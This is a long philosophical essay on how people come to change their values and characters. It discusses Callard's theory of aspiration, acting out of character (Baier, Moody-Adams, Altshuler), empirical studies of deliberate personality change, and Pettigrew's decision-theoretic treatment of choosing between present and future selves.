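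### Whether the inkling already belongs to the old self

The most detailed criticism of this account is in Wolfson's *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (2024). Wolfson thinks Callard makes the student too ignorant. If the concert moved her, she already has some acquaintance with what is good about music. She can say that she liked what she heard and hopes to get more out of music than she does now. This seems a perfectly good reason for taking a class, and it doesn't require a special kind of rationality. Wolfson also argues that the two faces of a proleptic reason are really two reasons, one the student has and one she doesn't have yet.

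Wolfson compares the student to someone who eats a Provençal beef stew in a restaurant and sets out to learn how to make it. The diner doesn't know what making it involves, but nobody would find her behaviour paradoxical. But this comparison helps Callard more than Wolfson intends. The diner can check her attempts against her memory of the stew, whereas the student has no memory of how she will hear the music in three years, so her present liking is a much poorer guide to whether she is succeeding.

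Wolfson also complains that Callard's aspirants hardly seem to want anything. The music student in her example respects music, fights off sleep and rewards herself with chocolate, but rarely enjoys what she hears. Wolfson prefers the account of love in Plato's *Symposium*, where the priestess Diotima says that lovers of wisdom are neither wise nor ignorant. They desire wisdom because they have encountered it and don't yet have it. This seems closer to how most people come to love music. Callard can accept this account, since she says that a spark of interest often starts the process. But the more she relies on this initial interest, the more the student's behaviour comes from something already in her.

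The first attraction belongs to the old self, in the sense that the student feels it before she acquires the new value, but it doesn't follow that she already had that value. Callard imagines someone who happens to be in Osaka and eats extraordinarily well. His delight is his own, but it doesn't commit him to a serious, lifelong interest in food, and most people who enjoy such a meal don't develop one. If he does develop a passion for cooking, neither the meal nor his earlier values will fully explain it, because he will also have spent years learning to taste differences he couldn't detect at first.

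This gives an answer to the question Mill left open of why admiration aroused by accident should be any more a person's own than the habit it replaces. Callard can say that the feeling isn't especially the person's own when it arrives, but that the value becomes her own through what she does with the feeling. Strawson would reply that her willingness to do the work must also have come from somewhere. He is right, and Callard's account doesn't make anyone responsible in his ultimate sense. It shows only that a change can be a person's own work without following from what she already valued.

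### Guidance from someone who doesn't exist

The student's present, imperfect grasp of music causes her to enrol and practise. Her future grasp is the standard for judging whether her earlier grasp and efforts were any good. Callard doesn't claim that the student's future self causes her to do anything, and it couldn't, because it doesn't exist yet and may never exist.

It is still hard to see how the aspirant can follow a standard she doesn't understand. Korsgaard holds that a rational agent's reasons must guide her actions. On Donald Davidson's theory, a person acts because a belief and a desire cause her to, and on one reading the desire must already specify what would count as success. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself. Callard says that neither Davidson's account nor Anscombe's fits the aspirant, who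 is dissatisfied with her own answer when asked why she is acting as she is. She suggests that both accounts describe people who already know what they are after, and that learners can also follow a standard by grasping it imperfectly and trying to grasp it better. Wolfson corrects Callard about Anscombe, whose claim concerned what a person is doing and not her reason for doing it, since the music student does know that she is taking a music class.

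Callard considers the simpler proposal that the student is guided by the value of music rather than by her future self. Music was worth listening to before she enrolled, so nothing in the future would have to guide her. Callard replies that pinching oneself at a concert is normally a sign of *not* appreciating music. We can see the student's pinching as a response to music only because she is trying to become someone who listens without pinching herself.

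A full appreciation of music makes sense of the student's behaviour, but that appreciation doesn't have to be her own. Her teacher already has it, and so, presumably, do many other listeners. If the student died in her second term, her efforts would still have been sensible, and her teacher could still say how well she had been doing. Callard thinks it matters little whether we speak of the future self or of the value, because on her view a self consists of what it values. But this case suggests that the student is guided mainly by the value and the people who already understand it, rather than by her future self.

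Talking about the value also makes the aspirant sound less self-absorbed. Wolfson objects that someone who wants to be a doctor usually wants to help sick people, and may never think about acquiring the values of medicine. Callard agrees that aspirants pay too much attention to themselves, but she counts this in favour of her theory. Someone who is trying to become kind but says something cruel may think about how hard she has been working on her empathy instead of the hurt she caused. Similarly, if Samantha has just resolved to stand her ground, she may spend a quarrel monitoring how firm she sounds and fail to notice that this time her brother is right.

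### Bad ends and failed attempts

A young man who wants to join the Mafia can go through everything the music student does. He dimly senses something fine about the life, imitates older men, and seeks their approval for things he doesn't yet enjoy doing. According to Wolfson, Callard denies that the young man is an aspirant, because there is no real value for him to come to appreciate. Wolfson finds this moralistic and thinks the theory needs only the idea of what someone values, which would let a person aspire to the Mafia's code of silence as well as to music. The magazine The Point reports a broader objection from the philosopher Kate Manne, that Callard champions aspiration without accounting for the pernicious things that go by the same name.

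If steady, self-directed work makes the student's change her own, it should make the recruit's change his own too, even if Callard reserves the word "aspiration" for good cases. We would certainly hold the recruit responsible for his change, and ten years later he could also look back and say that this was what he was after all along. Callard's account is therefore better at explaining how a person can be the author of new values than at showing that those values are worth having.

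Failure raises a different problem, because the aspirant never becomes the person who was supposed to provide the standard. One of Callard's first examples is Alcibiades, the politician in the *Symposium* who feels ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates and goes back to his old ways as soon as he leaves. Callard reads him as an aspirant to philosophy. Wolfson doubts this, since Alcibiades mainly pursues Socrates himself and shows little sign of seeing any good in the way Socrates lives.

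DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes a passage in which Callard says that, once an aspirant has got far enough, the right person may encourage her to keep trying or advise her to stop. That person can judge from the direction of her work so far. If only the end of the process could justify it, nobody could tell beforehand whether she should continue. A failed aspirant may therefore have been reasonable for quite a long time, and then unreasonable if she carried on after three patient teachers had told her to stop.

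The Samantha who cares only about peace can now begin to change if something gives her an inkling. Suppose she watches a colleague calmly refuse to take the blame for someone else's mistake, and feels an admiration she can't explain. Frankfurt would say that if this attracts her, she was never wholehearted about peace. Perhaps she wasn't, but it would be an exaggeration to say she already cared about being in the right. She might start with something small, such as waiting ten seconds before she apologises, without quite knowing why it matters. Her main disadvantage compared with the music student is that nobody teaches a class in this. Her family may also be poor judges of her progress, because they have benefited from her apologies.

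### Relapse

Alcibiades's trouble is common, and Samantha will have it too. White explains it by distinguishing two dimensions of practical identity. A person's reflective practical identity is roughly how she thinks of herself, as in Korsgaard's account. Her phenomenological practical identity is the part of her that shapes how the world appears to her. White takes this idea from Steven Crowell, who draws on Martin Heidegger. A carpenter usually looks at wood and nails and sees what he could do with them, without first telling himself that he is a carpenter and working out what follows. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty said that a person's projects make a thousand signs appear in the world, like the signs that guide visitors through a museum.

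The two dimensions usually support each other. Someone who thinks of herself as a friend is likely to notice when her friend is in trouble, and noticing it reminds her that she is a friend. But one dimension can be present without the other. Some new parents immediately see everything around them as parents do, while others who are just as committed have to remind themselves what a parent would do next, because the need for it doesn't yet strike them as it would someone more used to the role.

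When Samantha resolves to stop apologising, her reflective identity changes at once. She now thinks of herself as someone who apologises only when she is wrong. But when her brother raises his voice, an apology still seems called for. White calls this a residual practical identity, which still shapes how things appear to a person who no longer values herself under that description. It may also be mixed with the new identity, so that the same apology attracts and repels her at the same time.

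This helps to explain why her lapses are actions. If her identity depended only on how she values herself, an apology she has disowned would look like a twitch rather than an action. But the apology makes perfect sense to her when she makes it, and White says this is why it would disappoint her. Frankfurt could say she fails when she lapses, and Kane could say she does what she was partly trying to do. White can agree with both, because he doesn't think either her resolution or her habit is all of who she is.

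White also uses the distinction to separate a relapsing aspirant from someone making excuses. He returns to the father who stays late at the office after promising to attend a family event. Suppose the father now knows that work dominates his life. He might resign himself to it and say that this is just who he is. He might tell his exasperated family that he already has a good balance, while half suspecting that they are right. Or he might admit the problem and try to change, but stay late anyway because the request still pulls at him. In either of the last two cases he could say "that's not who I am", but in denial he would say it so that he can go on as before, and as an aspirant he would say it to renew his commitment to changing.

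White thinks resignation and denial are both in bad faith. The resigned man treats the way the world strikes him as a fact he can do nothing about, much as Sartre's champion of sincerity wants his friend to. The man in denial treats his opinion of himself as the whole truth and disowns the rest. By contrast, if someone catches Samantha apologising and asks whether she is that sort of person, she can sincerely say no, as long as she also admits that to some extent she still is.

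It can be hard to tell which of these people one is dealing with, even in one's own case. White concedes that much apparent aspiration could be denial, in which a person identifies with her improved self and disowns whatever doesn't fit. What Samantha does after a lapse is better evidence than a sincere feeling of commitment, which the man in denial may also have. She might ring her brother the next morning and tell him that she didn't mean the apology, or work out what about his voice set her off. If she has said "that's not who I am" after every quarrel for ten years and done nothing else, her brother would be right to stop believing her.

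White's Samantha may not be an aspirant in Callard's strict sense. She already dislikes apologising when she isn't wrong, so much of her work is self-cultivation, bringing her reactions into line with values she already holds. White says the tensions he describes are not confined to aspirants in Callard's sense. But self-cultivation and aspiration easily mix. Samantha may begin by wanting only to stop saying something false, and find after a year of practice that she has come to care about a kind of frankness with her brother that she hadn't known was possible.

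## Does acting out of character show a power separate from character?

Samantha's family could get used to the change over a year of practice, but her first refusal will surprise them, and her brother will probably say that it isn't like her. In "On the Old Saw That Character Is Destiny" (1990), Michele Moody-Adams argued that because people can surprise others by acting out of character, their characters are not their fate. As Altshuler explains Moody-Adams's view, the experiences that formed people's characters don't settle what they will do in every situation, and people whose habits conflict with their values can set out to correct the habits.

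The philosopher Annette Baier doubted that anyone acts wholly out of character. She held that an act that is out of character in one respect "will be still in character in another respect". If Baier is right, Samantha's refusal may come from a part of her character that her brother hadn't noticed, such as her dislike of saying things she doesn't believe, rather than from a power to overrule her character.

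### Becket's sackcloth

One of Baier's examples is Thomas Becket. In the *Henry II* chapter of his *History of England*, Hume describes the luxury in which Becket lived as the king's chancellor. He hunted, gambled and took seven hundred knights to the war at Toulouse at his own expense. Henry made him archbishop of Canterbury because he expected such an obliging friend to help limit the Church's privileges. Becket promptly resigned as chancellor. He lived on bread and water, made the water taste bad with herbs, and changed his sackcloth so seldom that it filled with vermin. Then he began to defend the Church against the king.

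Baier pointed to the sackcloth showing under Archbishop Becket's robes. Becket had stopped indulging his body but still cared how he looked.

Hume says that Becket took care to hide the sackcloth, but that this care was affected and made everyone notice the sackcloth more. So Becket looks vain whether he shows it or hides it. His medieval biographers drew the opposite conclusion from his hiding it. According to the Church Times, one of them wrote that Becket "declared war on himself" and decided to live as a monk inwardly, not outwardly. William of Canterbury wrote that he changed "as if transformed into another man".

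Hume had some other evidence that Becket had not changed, since Becket kept his retinue as splendid as before. But it is hard to think of anything Becket could have done with the sackcloth that would have convinced Hume otherwise.

Baier thought it unlikely but not impossible that people ever act wholly out of character, according to Brown and Morris's (2009) review of her book *Death and Character*. She also allowed that beliefs and desires may explain someone's oddest acts better than character does. Her other example is Henry himself. It was unlike him to misjudge a man so badly, but he did it by trusting a friend, which was like him.

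Baier (1985) had used Becket's story for a different purpose in *Explaining the Actions of the Explainers*, a reply to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel thought that we explain a rational action by showing that any rational agent would have done the same in that situation. Baier replied that Becket's pride and ambition make his choice understandable without showing that it was the only rational one. He could also have satisfied them by keeping both offices and remaining the king's ally, and we would have understood that too. People change their goals, values and norms, she wrote, and this doesn't puzzle us much as long as we can find some motive for it.

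If either choice would have made sense given Becket's character, then an act can be in character even though character didn't settle it in advance. This leaves Moody-Adams and Baier with less to disagree about. Moody-Adams can accept that Samantha refused out of honesty and still say that her character didn't force her to. Baier can agree, and add that no further power is needed to explain the refusal. They could still disagree about what decides between two parts of a character that favour different acts, which Campbell appealed to moral effort to explain.

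### Whether Baier's reply could be refuted

Hartman and Matheson (2022), in *The Out of Character Objection to the Character Condition on Moral Responsibility*, examine the claim that a person is responsible for an act only if one of her character traits motivated it. Many philosophers reject this claim because people are often to blame for acting out of character. David Brink gives the example of Richard Herrin, who deliberately murdered Bonnie Garland. Nobody would excuse Herrin just because the murder was out of character.

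Hartman and Matheson distinguish seven things that "out of character" might mean, and argue that most of them don't count against the claim that people are responsible only for acts connected to their character. Oedipus would never knowingly have married his mother, but he didn't know who she was, so he isn't responsible. A woman raised among thieves may steal for the first time at thirty, though she has had the inclination for years. Sally, who is tight-fisted, pays for everyone's dinner one evening out of a generosity that is weak but still part of her character. Someone who acts on a racist tendency that she rejects is also acting on part of her character. The claim would be in doubt only if someone were responsible for an act done for a reason wholly disconnected from her character, which Hartman and Matheson call a pure reason.

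Hartman and Matheson test this on a mild-mannered professor who learns that a journal has rejected his paper and then harshly reproaches a teaching assistant. The other assistants say that this is unlike him, but they still blame him. He may be touchy about his work, which would explain the outburst. Hartman and Matheson doubt that the story would describe a real human being if we stipulated that no trait influenced him. In their view, nobody can point to a real act that was obviously done for a pure reason.

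That seems right, but it is a limited result. The professor's touchiness is a guess made after he lost his temper. We can nearly always think of a trait that would explain what somebody did, but that doesn't show they had it.

Hartman and Matheson's definition of a trait partly guards against this. A trait has to last, show itself in a broad enough range of similar situations, and reflect well or badly on the person. So if the professor is touchy about his work, he will probably also bristle at a hostile question after a lecture and brood over a bad review. If he takes these things calmly for the next ten years, the explanation was probably wrong.

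How much protection this gives depends on how narrow a trait can be. John Doris thinks people have many local traits, so that someone might be temperate in public but not at home. Christian Miller thinks people have broader traits that are mixed, so that a single trait leads someone to help in one situation and not in another. Miller admits it is unclear what behaviour such a trait would rule out. If there is no limit on how narrow or mixed traits can be, every act will be in character. For example, a disposition to refuse one's brother an apology in the kitchen after a bad day at work is only a description of what Samantha did.

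Hartman and Matheson consider the worry that their condition would then be trivial. They answer that it is meant to explain why someone remains responsible after the act, since her trait is still there to be assessed. They add that an unrepresentative trait may still give her a partial excuse. This is a fair defence of their condition, but it doesn't help Baier against Moody-Adams. If traits have to show up in other situations, Baier's reply is probably true of most surprising acts but might be false of some. If they don't have to, the reply can't be false, and it doesn't explain why Samantha refused.

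### Two descriptions of one act

Altshuler thinks this dispute comes from a general difficulty in explaining action. Suppose Samantha's honesty explains why she refused to apologise. If we add that she *decided* to refuse, the decision seems to add nothing to the explanation. But if the decision explains the refusal, her honesty was only a suggestion she was free to ignore. Citing her beliefs and desires doesn't help, because she has many desires she never acts on, and we still need to know why she acted on this one.

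Theories therefore tend to explain action by character or by the will, but not both. Frankfurt and Williams both write about decisions and the will, but Altshuler thinks their theories explain action entirely by character. The opposite approach traces each act to a separate act of will. A trait is then only a summary of what someone has done so far, so calling Samantha a peacemaker would describe thirty years of apologies but give no reason to expect another.

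Altshuler puts Kane near this second group because Kane makes character an effect of earlier acts of will. Altshuler says that, on Kane's view, a person could in theory will any trait into existence. This seems unfair to Kane, who thinks that a self-forming choice requires strong motives for each option.

Altshuler argues that we need both explanations. He imagines being a jealous man who plants a GPS tracker on his partner. His jealousy largely explains what he did and would help other people predict what he will do next, but it doesn't justify planting the tracker. Now suppose that he takes the tracker back to the shop because trust matters to him and this disposition outweighed his jealousy. He has a good justification, since spying on someone is incompatible with trusting her. But Altshuler argues that if his character alone explains why he returned the tracker, then the justification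 doesn't explain it. He would have returned it because he happened to have a certain trait, not because trust gave him a reason to. Altshuler thinks that to say he acted *for* that reason, we have to say that he chose to.

This step needs more argument. Caring about trust largely means treating it as a reason, so the man's trait could explain what he did by explaining why that reason moved him. Altshuler comes close to accepting this when he says that responding to reasons may itself be a character trait. But he worries that the man's dispositions would then be responding to the reason, and not the man himself. That is a worry only if the man is something other than his dispositions, and Altshuler goes on to doubt that character and will are separate.

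His own proposal borrows from Donald Davidson, who held that mental events are physical events under another description. Altshuler suggests that acting from character and willing an act can likewise be two descriptions of one exercise of agency. If we tell Samantha's brother that she's honest, he learns what to expect from her, but if we tell him that she decided not to lie to him, we make her answerable for the refusal and invite him to ask for her reasons. People often combine the two kinds of description, as when they say that a chronic procrastinator has chosen to put off yet another task.

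Not every act can be described as both a choice and an expression of character. Altshuler thinks we would distort some things that people do from character if we called them choices. He also thinks that some choices are hard to attribute to any trait, except perhaps a disposition to behave arbitrarily. Moody-Adams could look for her best examples among these choices, though an arbitrary choice is not an impressive exercise of the will.

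The proposal removes the redundancy, because there is only one event and the two descriptions have different uses. While Samantha is still deciding, she and her brother can both conclude from her record that she will probably apologise, but she can't use it to work out whether she *should*. The proposal doesn't settle Campbell's main question, which is whether the event had causes that made it inevitable, because an event can have two descriptions either way.

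It also shows that the argument from stable contents is ambiguous. Its premises are that an act is the agent's own only if she is its source, and that she is identical with her stable characteristics. But "source" can mean either what explains the act or who has to answer for it. Samantha's characteristics may explain her refusal, but we call it hers because she refused for a reason and can defend it. She can do that even if the refusal astonishes everyone who knows her.

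If Baier is right that people hardly ever act against their whole character, the argument still applies only to someone who comes to hold a value that nothing in her supports. A single surprising act doesn't show whether anyone ever comes to hold a value in this way.

### People who try to change their traits

Moody-Adams says that people can set out to correct their own characters, and psychologists have tested whether they succeed. Most of these studies use questionnaires about five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). These traits cover much less than character, since they leave out most of what a person values.

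Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion*, report that recent meta-analyses provide evidence that training programmes designed to change traits work, but that wanting to change is often not enough. Their own study followed 165 adults aged 19 to 78 through eight weekly group sessions. The first half of the course dealt mainly with stress and emotions, and the second with getting on with other people. Between sessions, participants had daily tasks, such as writing about themselves or arranging to meet someone.

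On a five-point scale, the participants' average rating of their own emotional stability rose from just under 2.9 to about 3.25, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people in a group differ. The gain was still there a year later. Extraversion rose from about 3.2 to 3.4 but had fallen back to 3.3 after a year, so at least half of that gain had disappeared. Only 100 people answered after a year. The researchers had expected younger adults to change more but found no evidence that they did.

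People who have spent eight weeks learning to stay calm may call themselves calmer because they expect to be. Küchler and colleagues therefore also used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when "me" shares a key with a word like "calm" or "talkative". On this test, participants came to associate themselves more strongly with extraversion but not with calmness, although their questionnaire answers had changed most on calmness. These analyses had no control group, but a separate paper used the project's waiting-list group as a control to show that the training worked.

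In the earlier *Volitional Personality Trait Change* (2015), Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley ran two sixteen-week studies, each with roughly 140 students, to test whether wanting to change makes a difference. Students who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to rate themselves slightly higher on it over time and to report more of the behaviour that goes with it. The researchers also tried to help some students change. This made no difference in the first study, but in the second they taught students to make specific plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", and those students changed more.

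Hudson and other colleagues later gave 377 students a choice of weekly challenges, such as starting a conversation with a stranger. In *You Have to Follow Through* (2019), they reported that students who completed more challenges changed more, but that accepting a challenge without completing it didn't help.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (2021), Mirjam Stieger and colleagues recruited 1,523 adults to work on a trait of their choice for three months with a smartphone coach. They randomly assigned some of them to wait a month before starting. Those who began at once changed more during that month than those who were waiting. By the end of the programme, people who wanted more of a trait rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher on it, and people who wanted less of one rated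 themselves lower by slightly more than that. The changes lasted for at least another three months.

Stieger and colleagues also asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the participants. These observers noticed a change of about a third of a standard deviation in people who wanted more of a trait, but did not reliably notice one in people who wanted less. So the participants who were trying to increase a trait were not just describing themselves differently. The study compared participants with the waiting group only for the first month, so the evidence for later changes is weaker.

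Schopenhauer could say that none of this changes a person's inborn character, and no questionnaire could disprove that. But the results fit much better with Mill's view that the wish to be different is one of the causes that shape a character, though apparently a weak one until the person acts on it.

### Acting more extraverted than one is

Samantha's first refusal was a single act against her habits, not a three-month programme. In the closest experiments, people act against their traits for a few days. In *Experimental manipulation of extraverted and introverted behavior and its effects on well-being*, Seth Margolis and Sonja Lyubomirsky (2020) had 131 people act extraverted for one week and introverted for another. Participants reported greater well-being in the extraverted week and less in the introverted one.

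Introverts may not be happier if they behave like extraverts. In *Costs and benefits of acting extraverted* (2019), Rowan Jacques-Hamilton, Jessie Sun and Luke Smillie randomly assigned 147 people either to act extraverted for a week or to follow other instructions. On average, acting extraverted led to more positive feelings, but the more introverted people were, the less they gained. Introverts also reported more tiredness and negative feelings, and they felt less authentic.

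The introverts could do what the experimenters asked, so a trait doesn't prevent someone from deliberately acting against it. Their loss of authenticity shows that people can be answerable for behaviour that doesn't feel like an expression of who they are. The introverts knew what they were doing and had agreed to it, so the sociable behaviour was their own in the sense that they were answerable for it. Samantha may feel the same loss of authenticity when she first refuses to apologise, but the feeling wouldn't show that the refusal wasn't her own.

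But these people acted as they did because a researcher had asked them to, which is not how Campbell thought people overrule their characters. Baier could point out that they were evidently cooperative. A week is also too short to tell whether the effort would get easier.

### Where the wish to change comes from

Everyone who joined Küchler and colleagues' course had chosen to. More than a thousand people completed the screening, but only 203 enrolled. They paid 80 euros, or 50 if they had low incomes, and could get half back by attending at least five sessions. Baier would say that wanting to be calmer, paying for a course and attending week after week all express character. Moody-Adams would say that these people were correcting their characters in the light of their values. The results are consistent with both descriptions, because the study began after the participants had already decided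 to change.

Traits can also change when nobody is trying to change them. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* describes a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies. Neuroticism fell and extraversion rose, although such treatments usually don't aim at these traits. A patient who enters therapy to stop having panic attacks may also become more sociable. So a change in someone's traits isn't by itself evidence that she willed it.

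To learn more about where the wish comes from, researchers would have to study people before any course was on offer. They could measure a large group in detail, then see who signed up, who persisted and who changed. If predictions of these outcomes grew more accurate as measurements of character improved, that would support Baier's side, because there would be less left for a separate power to explain.

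They could look for evidence against Baier in a similar way. Suppose they wrote down Samantha's dispositions in advance, in terms broad enough to yield predictions, and she then did something that none of those dispositions would have led anyone to expect, and never did anything like it again. If many people did such things, it would be hard to maintain that surprising acts always come from some other trait.

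Altshuler points out that if neither a person's motives nor her surroundings settled some feature of what she did, this shows at most that determinism is incomplete. It is not evidence of a power separate from character, because from outside, an effort of will that nothing explains looks the same as chance.

Campbell's theory suggests one difference. If moral effort is real, people's unexplained acts should match what they think they ought to do more often than they would by chance. But if Samantha's surprises regularly went that way, her friends would come to expect it and say she is more conscientious than they had thought. Baier would count that conscientiousness as part of her character.

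## By which values should a change of values be judged?

Most people who take a course to become calmer already want to be calm, so they can judge by their own standards whether it has worked. It is harder to judge a change that would alter the standards themselves. Suppose Nora spends her evenings reading. Some friends want her to join their band, and she expects that joining would lead her to love performing and lose most of her interest in books. The numbers below stand for how much she values each kind of evening.

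| | Reading | Performing |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's values now | 10 | 2 |
| Nora's values after the change | 3 | 12 |

If she stays as she is, she will read, and if she changes, she will perform. By her present values, reading is worth 10 and performing is worth 2, but by the values she would have after changing, reading is worth 3 and performing 12. She could know all this in advance and still not know whether to change.

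Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, addresses this problem using expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. A person assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability if she takes that option, then adds up the results. She picks the option with the highest total. This works well for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it doesn't specify which utilities to use when they are going to change. Pettigrew had a personal interest in the question, having struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child and watched friends who became parents start to value time with their child above time with their friends.

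### Judging by present values

Judging by present values, which Nora may think she has to do because she doesn't have any others yet, rules out almost every change in what a person values for its own sake. After such a change, she will spend her time on things she now ranks lower. If she ranked them higher, she would probably be doing them already.

By the same rule, people should protect themselves against changes they see coming. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign up for a pension scheme that will give 10 per cent of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He likes the idea now, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. If only his present values count, he should sign, and it is an advantage that he can't reverse the decision. Parfit's Russian nobleman reasoned the same way when he signed away his land.

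The rule has exceptions. A change of values can serve something the person already wants. If Nora is lonely and values the band's company at 9, an evening of performing is worth 11 to her now, and she should join even though she will end up caring about the music for its own sake. Changes of taste are another exception. Pettigrew recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. The reply is funny because he wants pleasure from food, and he would get it from broccoli if he learned to like it. If Nora reads only because she enjoys it, the same reasoning applies to her evenings. But if she thinks that reading is worthwhile, telling her that she will enjoy something else doesn't address her reason for reading.

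A higher-order desire of the kind Frankfurt described can also favour a change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time. He would nevertheless like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would help him do so. He can therefore approve of the change by a standard he already has. But Nora may be glad to be a reader now and just as glad to be a performer later. She would then have to ask which of these higher-order desires to trust, and any further desire she used to decide might change too. Even Giang could instead remove the conflict by ceasing to want to be like Gail.

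### Judging by later values

Callard's aspirant measures her efforts by the person she hopes to become, but she already suspects that the new value is worth having. As a general rule for choosing between possible changes, judging by later values is far too permissive. Nora would be glad to have become a performer, but she might be equally glad to have become a golfer or a gambler. To choose between these changes, she would have to compare how satisfied each later self would be, which would favor the self whose values were easiest to satisfy. By this rule, she should take a drug that would make her, at 50, value staring at a wall.

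Pettigrew finds the same fault in judging each life by the values a person would have while living it. His character Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation would suit her fairly well and police work would frustrate her. But if she trained for the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. On this approach, she should therefore join the police, however much it would change her. Pettigrew objects that this gives too little weight to what she values now. He asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to do anything that brought more satisfaction under different values.

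Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she'd had a different one. She can therefore predict that she will be glad she didn't wait, but this is plainly a poor reason not to wait.

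Sometimes later values can't settle a choice, because the agent would regret either option by the values she ended up with. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

### Weighing one self against another

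Pettigrew distinguishes the values a person has at a particular time from the values she should use to make a decision, which he thinks should be a weighted average of her values at different times. If Nora gives equal weight to her present and later selves, changing scores 7, the average of 2 and 12, and staying as she is scores 6.5, the average of 10 and 3, so she should join the band. If she gives 60 per cent of the weight to her present self, changing scores 6 and staying scores 7.2, so she should stay as she is. In general, with a weight of *w* on her present values, changing scores 2*w* + 12(1 − *w*) and staying scores 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*). She should change only if *w* is below 9/17, or about 53 per cent.

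The method assumes that both selves' numbers are on the same scale, but expected utility theory doesn't supply a common scale. As Pettigrew explains, a person's utilities are like temperatures, which we can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we halve both of the later Nora's numbers, to 1.5 and 6, they describe her preferences just as accurately. But with equal weights, changing then scores 4 and staying scores 5.75, which reverses the answer. One familiar remedy is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. The earlier Nora then gives staying 1 and changing 0, the later Nora gives the opposite scores, and the two options tie.

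It is also unclear which selves to include. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but now she has no interest in music and wants to study physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Most people would probably tell her to accept the university place, because she no longer wants to be in a band. But Nora will no longer love reading once she has changed. If past values don't count, the later Nora, a performer, can ignore the values she had as a reader, and the present Nora may wonder why she should give any weight to the performer's values.

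The decision therefore depends on the weights, and someone has to set them. Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing the objection that Nora's present values might already include how much consideration she wants to give her other selves, in which case she can just use her present values. He answers that what she values at a given time is distinct from what she should decide by. This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't settle whose view of the weights to accept. If Nora as a reader gives the performer a weight of only 10 per cent, staying wins by 9.3 to 3. If Nora as a performer gives the reader 10 per cent, changing wins by 11 to 3.7. The two selves would then disagree about the weights as well as about how to spend the evening.

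Pettigrew mentions the possibility of giving more weight to selves that resemble the present one. Large changes would then need a much bigger benefit to justify them than small ones. But Nora could become a performer in ten small steps, each acceptable to the person she was by then, even if she would have rejected the whole change at the start. Many people do change in this way, and it is hard to say whether the method has then guided them or only permitted each step as it came.

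Pettigrew gives good reasons against both extremes. A person who gives her present values no weight hardly has values at all, and one who gives them all the weight cannot escape them, however narrow they are. That leaves a wide range of weights, and both answers in Nora's case fall well within it.

### When the later numbers are unknown

The philosopher L. A. Paul would object that Nora can't know in advance that she will value performing at 12. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argued that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. The vampires all say it is wonderful, but they are judging by the values of vampires. If Nora can't tell what performing would be like for her, she can't assign it a utility. Paul suggests that in such cases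 people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, and who they would become in it.

Pettigrew discusses the reply that Nora can treat her future utilities as one more uncertainty. If she thinks she is equally likely to come to value performing at 12 or at 4, she can use the average, 8. She might base these estimates on what happened to other people who joined bands. Paul answers that such a decision would be inauthentic, because Nora would be choosing her life from evidence about other people and not from her own sense of what it would be like.

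Choosing a life partly from evidence about other people seems wiser than ignoring the evidence, and people often have to do it, though it may be uncomfortable. Paul's own suggestion relies on something Nora values now. If she is curious enough about the performer's life, her present values favour trying it, so this is another exception to the first rule. But she might be just as curious about life as a gambler, and then her curiosity would give her no reason to choose one over the other. Even if she somehow learned that the number was 12, she would still have to weigh it against the 10.

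### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach is to ask what Nora would value if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. This corrects some obvious errors. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass contains petrol. If he knew that, he wouldn't want it. Similarly, Nora may be wrong to think of performing as showing off, or she may be wrong about her own motives and mainly be trying to impress the drummer.

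In *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, Carlsmith considers whether this approach could help Korsgaard. Like Clarence, the minister who lost his faith, Nora has to choose between identities that the moral law permits. Carlsmith asks what she could base the choice on and examines three answers.

An agent could judge the change by the identities she already has. Carlsmith imagines a young man from an atheist family who opens the family Bible, is struck by a passage in Matthew, and wonders whether to become a Christian. Given his present identities, he values science and would like to see religion disappear. But he already knew that, and he is asking what he *should* value. In Carlsmith's words, "The accused cannot also be the judge." This is the problem with judging by present values, put in Korsgaard's terms.

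She could ask what a better-informed self would choose. Carlsmith's example is a businessman who meets a social worker and wonders whether he should care about the poor as she does. The social worker tells him that he would if he knew how much they were suffering. But suppose his job has taught him more about poverty than she knows, and he is also more rational than she is. He still has his question, because it is about how to value the facts. If we say that he doesn't fully understand poverty until it moves him, we have simply given the ideal businessman the social worker's values, and his agreement with her proves nothing. Korsgaard can't say that he has missed a fact about value either, because she denies that values exist independently of us.

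Finally, she could just choose, and the choice itself would make the new identity valuable. Carlsmith replies that a social worker doesn't think the poor matter because she chose to help them. If choosing created the value, it would also be impossible to say beforehand that one identity was better than another, even being an artist rather than a professional nose-picker. Taylor made a similar objection to radical choice.

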